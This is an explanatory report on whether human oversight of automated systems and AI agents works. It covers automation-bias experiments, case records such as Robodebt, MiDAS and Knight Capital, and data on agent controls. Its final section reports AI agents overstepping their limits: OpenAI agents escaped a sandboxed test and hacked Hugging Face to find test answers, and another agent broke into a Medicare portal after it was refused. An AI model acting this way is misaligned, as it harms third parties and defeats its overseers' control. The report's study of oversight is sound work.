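The cap also has to cover the whole account. Five agents with separate €2,000 caps can spend €10,000 between them. Even a single shared cap can fail if the gateway handles requests in parallel. If two €50 payments arrive when the total is €1,950, and the gateway checks both before recording either, it lets both through and the total reaches €2,050. The gateway must therefore check and record each payment in one atomic operation.

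The gateway cannot distinguish faulty payments from correct ones, so a low cap also blocks legitimate work. An office that sometimes needs to pay 100 invoices of €50 at once would have to set the cap at €5,000 or have someone available to lift it.

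## Experiments on people who oversee machines

A spending cap works even if nobody is watching, but the person who lifts it has to tell a faulty batch of payments from a legitimate one. Approval gates and stop functions depend on the same ability, and so does human review that takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Experiments can test this ability because researchers know which of the machine's outputs are wrong and can count how many of those errors people catch.

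### What the policies assume

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) covers 41 policy documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. The documents rarely cite evidence that people can provide this oversight.

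Green concludes from existing research that people mostly cannot oversee algorithms effectively. London police who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants, which led to more detentions. The judges had full authority to reject the advice, but Green finds that they typically used that authority in harmful ways.

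His review covers many fields but does not pool the results, so it gives no average for how often oversight fails. It also includes a counterexample in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

### When a person improves on the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to compare people working with AI against people alone and AI alone. It measured the differences with Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

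People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two (person or AI) working alone (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One team in the sample used the same set-up for different tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. When the task was classifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

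This is a problem for oversight, since organisations often adopt a system because it outperforms their staff. However, an overseer who introduces several small errors may still be worth having if they prevent one disastrous action, and the pooled scores cannot show this. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results also provide little evidence about people who watch a system that acts by itself.

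The same researchers found a similar pattern for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (−0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects included a test of the AI alone. AI agents did most of the reviewing, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

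### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Automation bias is easiest to measure when researchers plant the errors themselves. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected breast cancer. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

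| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The experiment cannot show how often this happens in hospitals, because the AI was simulated and the researchers set its error rate.

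AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that in another mammography experiment, radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested there was nothing to find. Eye tracking showed that they also looked less closely at those images. This suggests that automation bias comes partly from not looking for contrary evidence, rather than from seeing it and trusting the machine anyway.

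Results conflict on whether experience fully protects people from automation bias. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 23.3% of the scans unremarkable, down from 63.3% without AI. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63.3% either way. But that group contributed only 30 such readings, too few to conclude that experts are unaffected.

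### Identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

The likelihood of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% among people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. This suggests that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But the figures include changes after both good and bad advice, so a lower rate is not necessarily better. The participants were also members of the public playing a game, not trained operators.

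The follow-up study *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%, where the total includes trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the researchers' statistical model gives 8.3% and 18.2%.

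Training may explain the difference, but the experiment cannot establish this because people were not randomly assigned to West Point and the two surveys took place three years apart. When the AI's advice was correct, both groups stuck with their first answer in about 45% of trials. Kahn and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the rejection of good advice because it comes from a machine, but they acknowledge that some participants may simply have been confident in their first answer.

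The error rates here are far lower than among the radiologists. One possible reason is that participants had to commit to an answer before seeing any advice, whereas the radiologists saw the suggestion while rating each image. The tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### Professionals and a biased adviser

The European Commission's research centre tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination, one of the purposes of oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or loan. Some had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had an AI that favoured men and Germans.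 The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not make them more cautious than the others. They followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Participants tended to prefer women when they had no AI, but the discriminatory AI shifted their choices against women. The fair AI removed the gender difference but not the bias based on nationality.

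However, participants did not follow either AI closely. Even when the AI gave one applicant a much better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The researchers therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. Advice can evidently make a group's decisions more discriminatory even if most members pay little attention to it.

The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this, but the overseers probably reduced the effect of the AI's bias, since they followed it so loosely. The experiment did not measure by how much, because the discriminatory AI never chose applicants by itself. The stakes were also small, with participants earning a few euros for picking applicants who did well at sums or repaid a loan in a game.

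In interviews afterwards, 13 participants discussed how they made such decisions at work. They put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

### Approving what an agent does

Advice is usually a single suggestion, whereas an AI agent may take dozens of steps and produce work that only looks finished. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent whose work contained silent defects (faults that cause no visible error). Participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed the defects. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied considerably.

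The study had 36 participants and covered only programming tasks, so its results do not establish how often overseers of other agents fail. It does show that activity is a poor measure of oversight, because these participants would have looked diligent in a record of tests run and files opened.

Organisations can also reduce the number of actions people have to approve. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares approving every action, letting a model decide which actions need approval, and having users write standing rules in advance. The model allowed eight of 18 actions without asking and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the assigned task. The test used only a small set of prepared actions, and the user still had to recognise the seven as overreach.

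Systems with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. An office that chose between agents on accuracy alone could give its reviewers about a third more work.

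### Loss of skill

A person who stops doing a task may gradually lose the ability to check it. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, gives the hypothetical example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them and may no longer notice a strategic omission. It recommends regular practice without the system, just as pilots have to practice flying without autopilot.

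Direct evidence is scarce, but a study of colonoscopies points the same way. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of examinations done without AI afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. It also measured doctors doing the task themselves, rather than checking a machine's work.

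Most oversight experiments are too short to detect such a decline. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their 2026 estimates do not establish any effect on long-term skill. An overseer who performs well in a first-week test may still perform worse after two years in the job.

### What improves oversight

The best-supported technique is to have people decide before they see the machine's answer. Green cites experiments in which this improved joint decisions, though he doubts that any such design can fully solve the problem. It also adds work, because the reviewer has to do the original task. A caseworker could assess a benefits file this way, but she could hardly work out in advance every step an agent should take.

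Overseers also need independent information. In the coding study, people needed a test that could reveal the hidden defect, and more of the usual checks would not have helped. Similarly, a caseworker who sees only the agent's summary of a bank record cannot discover that the agent misread the record.

The evidence on time is less clear. Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds could have both less time and a more obscured aircraft, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of time. In interviews and a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said that time and fatigue, among other things, affect how closely they monitor an agent.

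People cannot correct a machine's output unless they have the authority to refuse it. But the American judges had that authority and often used it badly, and the professionals in the Commission's study were unsure when to use it. Dratsch suggested that making people feel accountable for their decisions could also reduce automation bias, according to Medical Xpress (2023), but his experiment did not test this. Green says training reduces the bias somewhat but does not eliminate it.

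Findings differ most on whether it helps for the AI to explain itself. Vaccaro and colleagues found in their 2024 analysis that explanations made no significant difference, but in 2026 they found larger gains over people working alone when the AI gave explanations. The 2026 finding is exploratory, and the two analyses covered different AI systems. It also concerns overall performance, which can improve even if people miss more of the AI's mistakes. Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more. The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor advice even after an explanation and several rounds of practice.

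### Six hundred requests a day

Suppose the agent in the imaginary benefits office sends a caseworker 600 requests a day, and she spends 30 seconds on each. Reviewing them takes five hours. If 1% of the requests are harmful and she misses 40% of those, she lets through an average of 2.4 of the six harmful requests each day, or about 12 in a five-day week.

These figures are invented, but a 40% miss rate is not especially pessimistic. Even the very experienced radiologists went wrong on more than half of the misleading suggestions. Harmful requests are also rare in this example, which may make them harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

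If the caseworker refuses only harmful requests, she still approves more than 99% of the requests she sees, so her approval rate is a poor measure of how carefully she reviews them.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more requests to a person can make a system less safe, because each one uses up attention. Suppose a filter picks out 150 of the 600 requests, so that the caseworker can spend two minutes on each in the same five hours. If the filter catches a share *f* of the harmful requests and she stops a share *d* of those that reach her, the number that get through each day is

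6 × (1 − *f* × *d*).

With no filter, *f* is 1 and *d* is 0.6, which gives 2.4. If the filter catches 90% and the extra time lets her stop 80% of those, the number falls to about 1.7. If the filter catches only 70% and she still stops 80% of those, the number rises to about 2.6, which is worse than having her review everything. The filter helps only if *f* × *d* is greater than 0.6.

The office would need to measure both shares, but harmful requests that the caseworker missed would look like safe ones she correctly approved. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or retraining. The office could plant harmful requests that would have no effect if approved. If the caseworker missed eight out of 20, her estimated miss rate would be 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be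 anywhere from 19% to 64%. A useful estimate would take many more planted requests, and each would add to her workload.

### Whether weak oversight is better than none

Green's main objection is that oversight rules can make a bad system seem acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green points out that a score has a purpose only if it is allowed to change sentences, in which case it needs to be reliable.

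He also argues that oversight shifts blame. The Austrian employment service promoted an algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when critics pointed out its limitations. If the algorithm fails, managers can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error, even though the managers chose the system and set that employee's workload.

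Defenders of oversight can reply that imperfect review still prevents harm. The caseworker stops more than half of the six harmful requests, all of which would go through without her. The Parliament Magazine notes that human operators have intervened successfully when self-driving cars got into danger. If the reviewer is named, claimants can also question her and courts can summon her.

This is a good reason to keep reviewers in a system that is already running, but a weaker reason to introduce the system. If the office would never have let the agent suspend payments without a reviewer, the system should be compared with caseworkers doing the job themselves, who may have caused fewer than the 2.4 harmful suspensions a day. The reply about accountability also works only if the people who set the workload are held responsible for it, because a caseworker with 30 seconds per file can answer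 for a careless click but not for being given 600 files.

Green does not measure how often oversight rules lead governments to adopt systems they would otherwise have rejected, but his remedy does not depend on knowing this. He proposes that before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, an agency should have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval. The AI Act will require the benefits office to describe its oversight arrangements to an authority before first use, but not to show that its caseworkers can catch the agent's mistakes.

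## Case records of automated systems that did harm

When a reviewer misses an automated system's mistake in real use, the harm depends partly on how long the system keeps repeating it. Court judgments, official inquiries and regulators' orders document this for a handful of systems, along with the rules that applied to them.

Most of these systems were not AI in today's sense. Australia's Robodebt did little more than divide a sum of money by a number of fortnights, and a federal judge described Michigan's fraud software as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". They are still relevant to whether AI is effectively limited, because many of the rules restrict an act, such as stopping a payment, whatever software carries it out. These systems may have been easier to correct than an AI agent would be. A fixed formula makes the same mistake in every file, so a court that identifies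 it once can settle thousands of cases, whereas an agent may make a different mistake each time.

### Robodebt

The Australian government ran Robodebt from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. The system took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, lost the job, and then claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The tax records show A$13,000 for the year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$500 a fortnight, so the claimant appears to have hidden that amount each fortnight while on benefits.

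The person then had to explain the discrepancy. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), anyone who did not provide enough information owed a debt, which the government could collect from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million.

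The rule that made these debts unlawful did not concern autonomy. A clerk who did the same calculations by hand would also have broken it, but would have issued the debts far more slowly. Benefit rates depended on what people actually earned each fortnight. The declarations in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) therefore treat a debt as invalid if it rested solely on averaged tax data, with nothing to suggest that the person's income was steady.

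Officials knew of the problem before the scheme began. The 2026 judgment quotes a Royal Commission's finding that government lawyers had raised concerns about averaging in late 2014. A ministerial briefing in February 2015 noted that the law would have to change. The proposal sent for Cabinet approval did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the way officials assessed income would stay the same.

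Tribunals later rejected income averaging in many individual cases, but the government kept using it for everyone else. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's prudential regulator, APRA, dates heavy public criticism to the end of 2016, almost three years before the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaging alone. Claimants filed their class action the same month as the announcement.

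Compensation has taken longer still. In 2021 a judge approved a settlement of about A$112 million and saw little evidence that officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These supported a new allegation that officials had knowingly or recklessly abused their powers. The case settled for up to A$548.5 million more before that allegation went to trial. The court expects the last payments by the end of July 2028, 13 years after the scheme started.

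The New Daily (2026) puts Robodebt's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Ministers had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency allowed its software, MiDAS, to do more on its own. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*, MiDAS could flag a discrepancy, send the claimant a questionnaire, decide that the claimant had committed fraud, issue the notice and start collecting the money. It was supposed to decide whether claimants had lied on purpose, but it had no means of assessing intent. It found intentional fraud when a claimant did not reply within 10 or 14 days, or when she ticked certain boxes, even if she also indicated that any mistake was unintentional.

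Patti Jo Cahoo had stopped claiming benefits in 2013 and no longer read the messages in her online account. In 2015 the agency billed her $7,095 for overpaid benefits, plus a penalty of four times that amount, $28,380, because she had not answered a questionnaire posted to the account.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and that the state found 93% of the decisions it had reviewed by then to be wrong. The state went on to review about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. It reversed 47.5% of the first 14,454, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

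Staff involvement may explain part of this difference, but the two groups of cases could also have differed in other ways. A reversal did not always mean the claimant was innocent, since the state also reversed findings when it lacked adequate evidence. In 72% of the reversals in the second group, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter, much as Robodebt did over longer periods. Adding a person did not remove that error, because staff applied the same decision rules as the software.

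A consulting firm had advised the agency to have examiners review the system's recommendations. Under its proposal, examiners would have needed a manager's approval only when they disagreed with the system, which would have given them a reason to agree.

The agency's logs were better evidence of human involvement than its staff's recollection. MiDAS recorded the word "batch" next to any step it took automatically. An agency witness testified that an examiner had decided claimant Kristen Mendyk's case, but the log showed "batch" at each stage. The steps came seconds apart, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

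Unlike Robodebt, MiDAS conflicted with a rule about autonomy itself. In September 2015 the US Department of Labor warned the agency that a fraud determination "may not be made by an automated system". The agency's director replied that her staff had searched the regulations and found no such limit. She had already switched off the automatic decisions in August, after employees told her that the system was finding fraud too often, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. The department formally found a violation in November.

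MiDAS had by then been making these decisions for 22 months. Michigan later passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. As is often the case with such laws, it leaves open how much a person must contribute to a finding.

In December 2014 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency still seized his tax refund in June 2015. It declared its decision void that September and later returned his money. Almost seven years after he sued, the Michigan Supreme Court confirmed in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) that people in his position could seek damages from the state. Another claimant, Karl Williams, had already lost his claim because he missed a six-month deadline.

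The Michigan Court of Claims gave final approval to a $20 million settlement of the Bauserman class action on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*, from the claimants' lawyers, Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers, reports that more than 3,000 people can share the settlement, an average of less than $6,700 each.

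Efforts to hold individual officials liable were less successful. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled for two supervisors because the remaining claimants had not shown that the procedures in their cases violated clearly established law. That test favours officials who automate something in a new way, since courts will seldom have ruled on it before.

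### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit claims by their risk of error or fraud. Officials examined the claims with the highest scores, so the model did not formally decide anything. But they were not told why a claim had scored highly, so they had little basis for disagreeing with the score.

The consequences were severe because the authority read the law as all or nothing. A parent who could not prove that she had paid a small part of the childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Most parents who sued lost because the country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. The National Ombudsman had criticised the authority's treatment of 232 families in August 2017, but the Ombudsman's recommendations are not binding.

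A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that the tax authority had done parents "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month. It promised each recognised victim at least €30,000. In December 2021, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of data about nationality, including in the risk model. The fine was not based on the rule against solely automated decisions. Officials had taken part in the decisions, as that rule requires, but this had protected very few parents.

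### Drivers and couriers

Uber closed the accounts of several drivers whom its software had flagged for fraud, and similarly argued that employees had reviewed each case. A court in Amsterdam accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court disagreed on 4 April 2023. It found that Uber had not shown that the human review was much more than a purely symbolic act.

Someone who loses work or income usually cannot prove how carefully an unseen reviewer looked at their file. In applying Article 22 of the GDPR, the appeal court expected the company to produce that evidence. On the same day, the court ruled that the ride-hailing company Ola had to explain its automated assessments of drivers, including a score for the probability of fraud.

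The Uber drivers filed their case in October 2020 and waited nearly two and a half years for a ruling that mainly entitled them to information. Later in 2023, a court imposed penalties of more than half a million euros on Uber for failing to give two of the drivers an adequate explanation.

Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, a food delivery company owned by Glovo, €2.6 million in June 2021 and ordered changes. Foodinho's software rated couriers and used the ratings to decide who could choose shifts first. Couriers had no adequate way to contest the result or reach a person. In November 2024 the authority fined the company another €5 million, partly because automated systems were still assigning work and blocking accounts without the required safeguards. The authority had opened that second investigation after a courier died in a road accident and the company's system sent him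 a message closing his account.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, code that the American broker Knight Capital had stopped using in 2003 nearly destroyed the company. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the failure step by step.

Knight was installing new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed one, and nobody checked his work. The new software reused a switch that had once activated older code, which was still on the eighth server. Orders that worked normally on the other seven servers set off that code on the eighth. The code was meant to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares, but Knight had moved the counting function in 2005 and never retested the code, so the server kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in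 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

Knight's staff had chances to intervene. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Senior staff noticed the growing positions soon after trading began, but their monitoring screen did not display the limits, sounded no alarm and fell behind when volumes were high. While trying to fix the fault, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made the problem worse.

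The account where the unwanted positions built up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any system that could block orders. By the end, the firm held about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. These had grown by roughly $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at $2 million might have triggered almost immediately.

The market access rule already required such controls, and Knight had been violating it for about a year. The rule was sound, but nobody outside the firm had checked whether Knight complied. Fourteen months after the losses, the SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty. This was under 3% of what the error had cost, so other brokers probably learned less from the penalty than from the loss.

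### The robotaxi that pulled over

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres.

A self-driving car normally reaches a safe state by pulling over, but here the attempt caused further injury. A stop function needs accurate information about the surroundings, which this car did not have.

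California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. It considered the cars unsafe and accused Cruise of misrepresenting information about them. The department said Cruise had not at first shown it video of the dragging. Cruise disputed this. In November 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. The suspension might have come sooner without that concealment. In December 2024 General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business.

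### Why some corrections took years

The seven records suggest that a system stops sooner when a regulator can withdraw permission to operate it than when the people it harms have to sue.

| Case | Time to correction | Who acted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 4 years 4 months from launch | Government, as claimants went to court | Payments until July 2028 |
| MiDAS | 22 months from launch | Agency, after staff warnings | Settlement approved in January 2024 |
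| Dutch childcare benefits | More than 5 years from the model's introduction | Government, under public and parliamentary pressure | At least €30,000 per recognised victim |
| Uber | Nearly 2½ years from filing to appeal ruling | Appeal court | Right to information; later penalties |
| Foodinho | Similar breaches over 3 years after the first order | Data protection authority | Fines of €2.6 million and €5 million |
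| Knight Capital | 45 minutes from the first faulty orders | The firm's own staff | $12 million penalty after 14 months |
| Cruise | 22 days from the crash | State regulator | Suspension; business later closed |

Only Cruise clearly fits the first half of this pattern. Knight Capital's system was stopped faster, but not by the SEC. MiDAS fits the second half badly, because the agency switched off the automatic decisions before Bauserman sued. The lawsuits took years to produce compensation, but that is not how long it took to stop the system.

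A regulator's power to stop a system quickly is useful only if the regulator understands what went wrong and is willing to act. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after an automated flight control function repeatedly pushed its nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The US Federal Aviation Administration had certified the aircraft and could have grounded it, but did not do so until 13 March 2019, more than four months later, after a second crash in Ethiopia had brought the deaths to 346.

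Financial incentives may explain as much as licensing does. Knight lost its own capital with every faulty trade, so it had a strong reason to stop. The Australian government collected A$751 million from its errors, and agencies in Michigan and the Netherlands also collected money from people who owed less than claimed, or nothing. Some harms were also easier to see than others. A car dragging a pedestrian leaves video and witnesses, while hundreds of thousands of people who each receive a debt letter may assume that they made a mistake themselves.

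These explanations are hard to separate with only seven cases, particularly because a government body ran the system in three of the slow ones. In each of those three, no outside authority had licensed the system, the state profited from the mistakes, and the victims were scattered.

How such cases become known also distorts the comparison. Governments set up inquiries when harm has gone on for a long time, so an office that quickly noticed a faulty formula and repaid everyone would not appear here. This makes correction without a licence look slower than it usually is. Accidents that licensing prevented are also missing, because an applicant that a regulator rightly turns away never gets the chance to cause one. Some harm also stays hidden because nobody traces it to a machine.

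The imaginary benefits office resembles the slow cases in most respects. It saves money whenever its agent wrongly suspends someone, its claimants do not know one another, and it needed no licence to switch the agent on. A data protection authority could intervene, so claimants might not have to sue. But Foodinho shows that the authority's order may not hold, and even the 22 days California took would be too long for a claimant whose rent is due next week.

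## Observation of AI agents in use

AI agents have a much shorter public record than benefit formulas or trading software. The evidence comes mainly from developers' documentation, one developer's usage data on its own product, and a few incidents.

### What developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents, chosen from 95 candidates, as they stood on 31 December 2025. To qualify, an agent had to plan and carry out several steps with little supervision, choose its own tools, make changes on a computer and handle loosely worded instructions. It also had to be a general-purpose product that the public could use without programming skills, and it needed some sign of importance, such as 10,000 online searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion.

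Twelve of the 30 are chat applications with tools, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code. Five are agents that operate a web browser or a device, and 13 are platforms where businesses set up their own agents.

For each product, the team filled in 45 fields, including approval requirements, monitoring, emergency stops and outside testing. They used only public information and did not test the agents. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

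| What the team found in public sources | Products out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A reference to an AI safety framework | 15 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, not just the model behind it | 4 |
| Safety testing by a third party | 3 |

For 25 products, the developer disclosed no results from its own safety tests. Four products, from Alibaba, HubSpot, IBM and n8n, act autonomously but have no documented stop option. The developers may have run tests or built stop options without publishing anything about them, but a customer who has to rely on public documents could not tell whether they had.

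Staufer and colleagues also found that on some business platforms, the customer can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. If the imaginary benefits office had built its agent on such a platform, a caseworker who wanted to stop wrongful suspensions might also have to stop the agent that answers claimants' letters.

AI agents ask for human approval only before some actions. Three command-line agents ask before they edit files or run commands, while some browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as payments. Once Perplexity's Comet or Browser Use's agent has started a task, users cannot easily intervene until it finishes. On six business platforms, an event such as a new email can trigger an agent that completes its work without human involvement. HubSpot's platform requires approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it.

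Outsiders may also struggle to recognise an agent. For 21 of the products, the team found no documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with an AI. Only seven publish stable technical identifiers that a website could check.

### How often users let an agent act alone

Documentation shows which controls exist, but not whether people use them. The largest published set of usage data comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions with the company's models, including some through its coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code's default at the time was to ask users to approve each action, but they could switch to automatic approval.

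Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and users with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time, according to *The human in the loop illusion*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter article on the study. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions, according to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki.

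Many experienced users had therefore moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed. This may be a sensible use of attention for a programmer who can restore yesterday's code, but it would be less sensible in the benefits office, where mistakes are harder to undo.

These comparisons do not prove that experience makes people more trusting. Users who disliked the agent probably gave up before their 750th session, so the experienced group contains the people it suited best. The figures on automatic approval cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025.

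The median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds. At the 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch in a thousand exceeded, the length rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases. Anthropic concludes that people give its models less freedom than the models can handle.

That conclusion suits Anthropic, which sells the agent and also chose what to count. It was able to count approvals and interruptions, but neither count measures how many harmful actions users let through. Resilient Cyber also cites a 93% approval rate, which doesn't measure this either.

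On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making an automatic mode, with far fewer requests for approval, the default for its Pro, Max and Team subscribers. Later figures will therefore partly reflect the company's choice of default, as the earlier ones did.

### Agents that went beyond their task

The index covers only products that the public can use. Most of the serious incidents of 2026 involved agents that AI companies were training or testing internally, and outsiders know much less about those agents.

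In July 2026, OpenAI gave a large group of agents a cybersecurity test in an environment cut off from the internet. The agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents were looking for answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

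OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models were running with reduced safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings in the weeks before the breach, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI* dates the behaviour behind it to May. Yet Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked its outside reviewers, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The public therefore depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of the earlier weeks, when the company could have prevented the attack.

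In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent was asked to find information about public spending on medicine during an internal test in June. When a Medicare statistics portal refused some of its requests, the agent gained unauthorised access and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The company discovered the breach in August and emailed the agency responsible, Services Australia, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach occurred.

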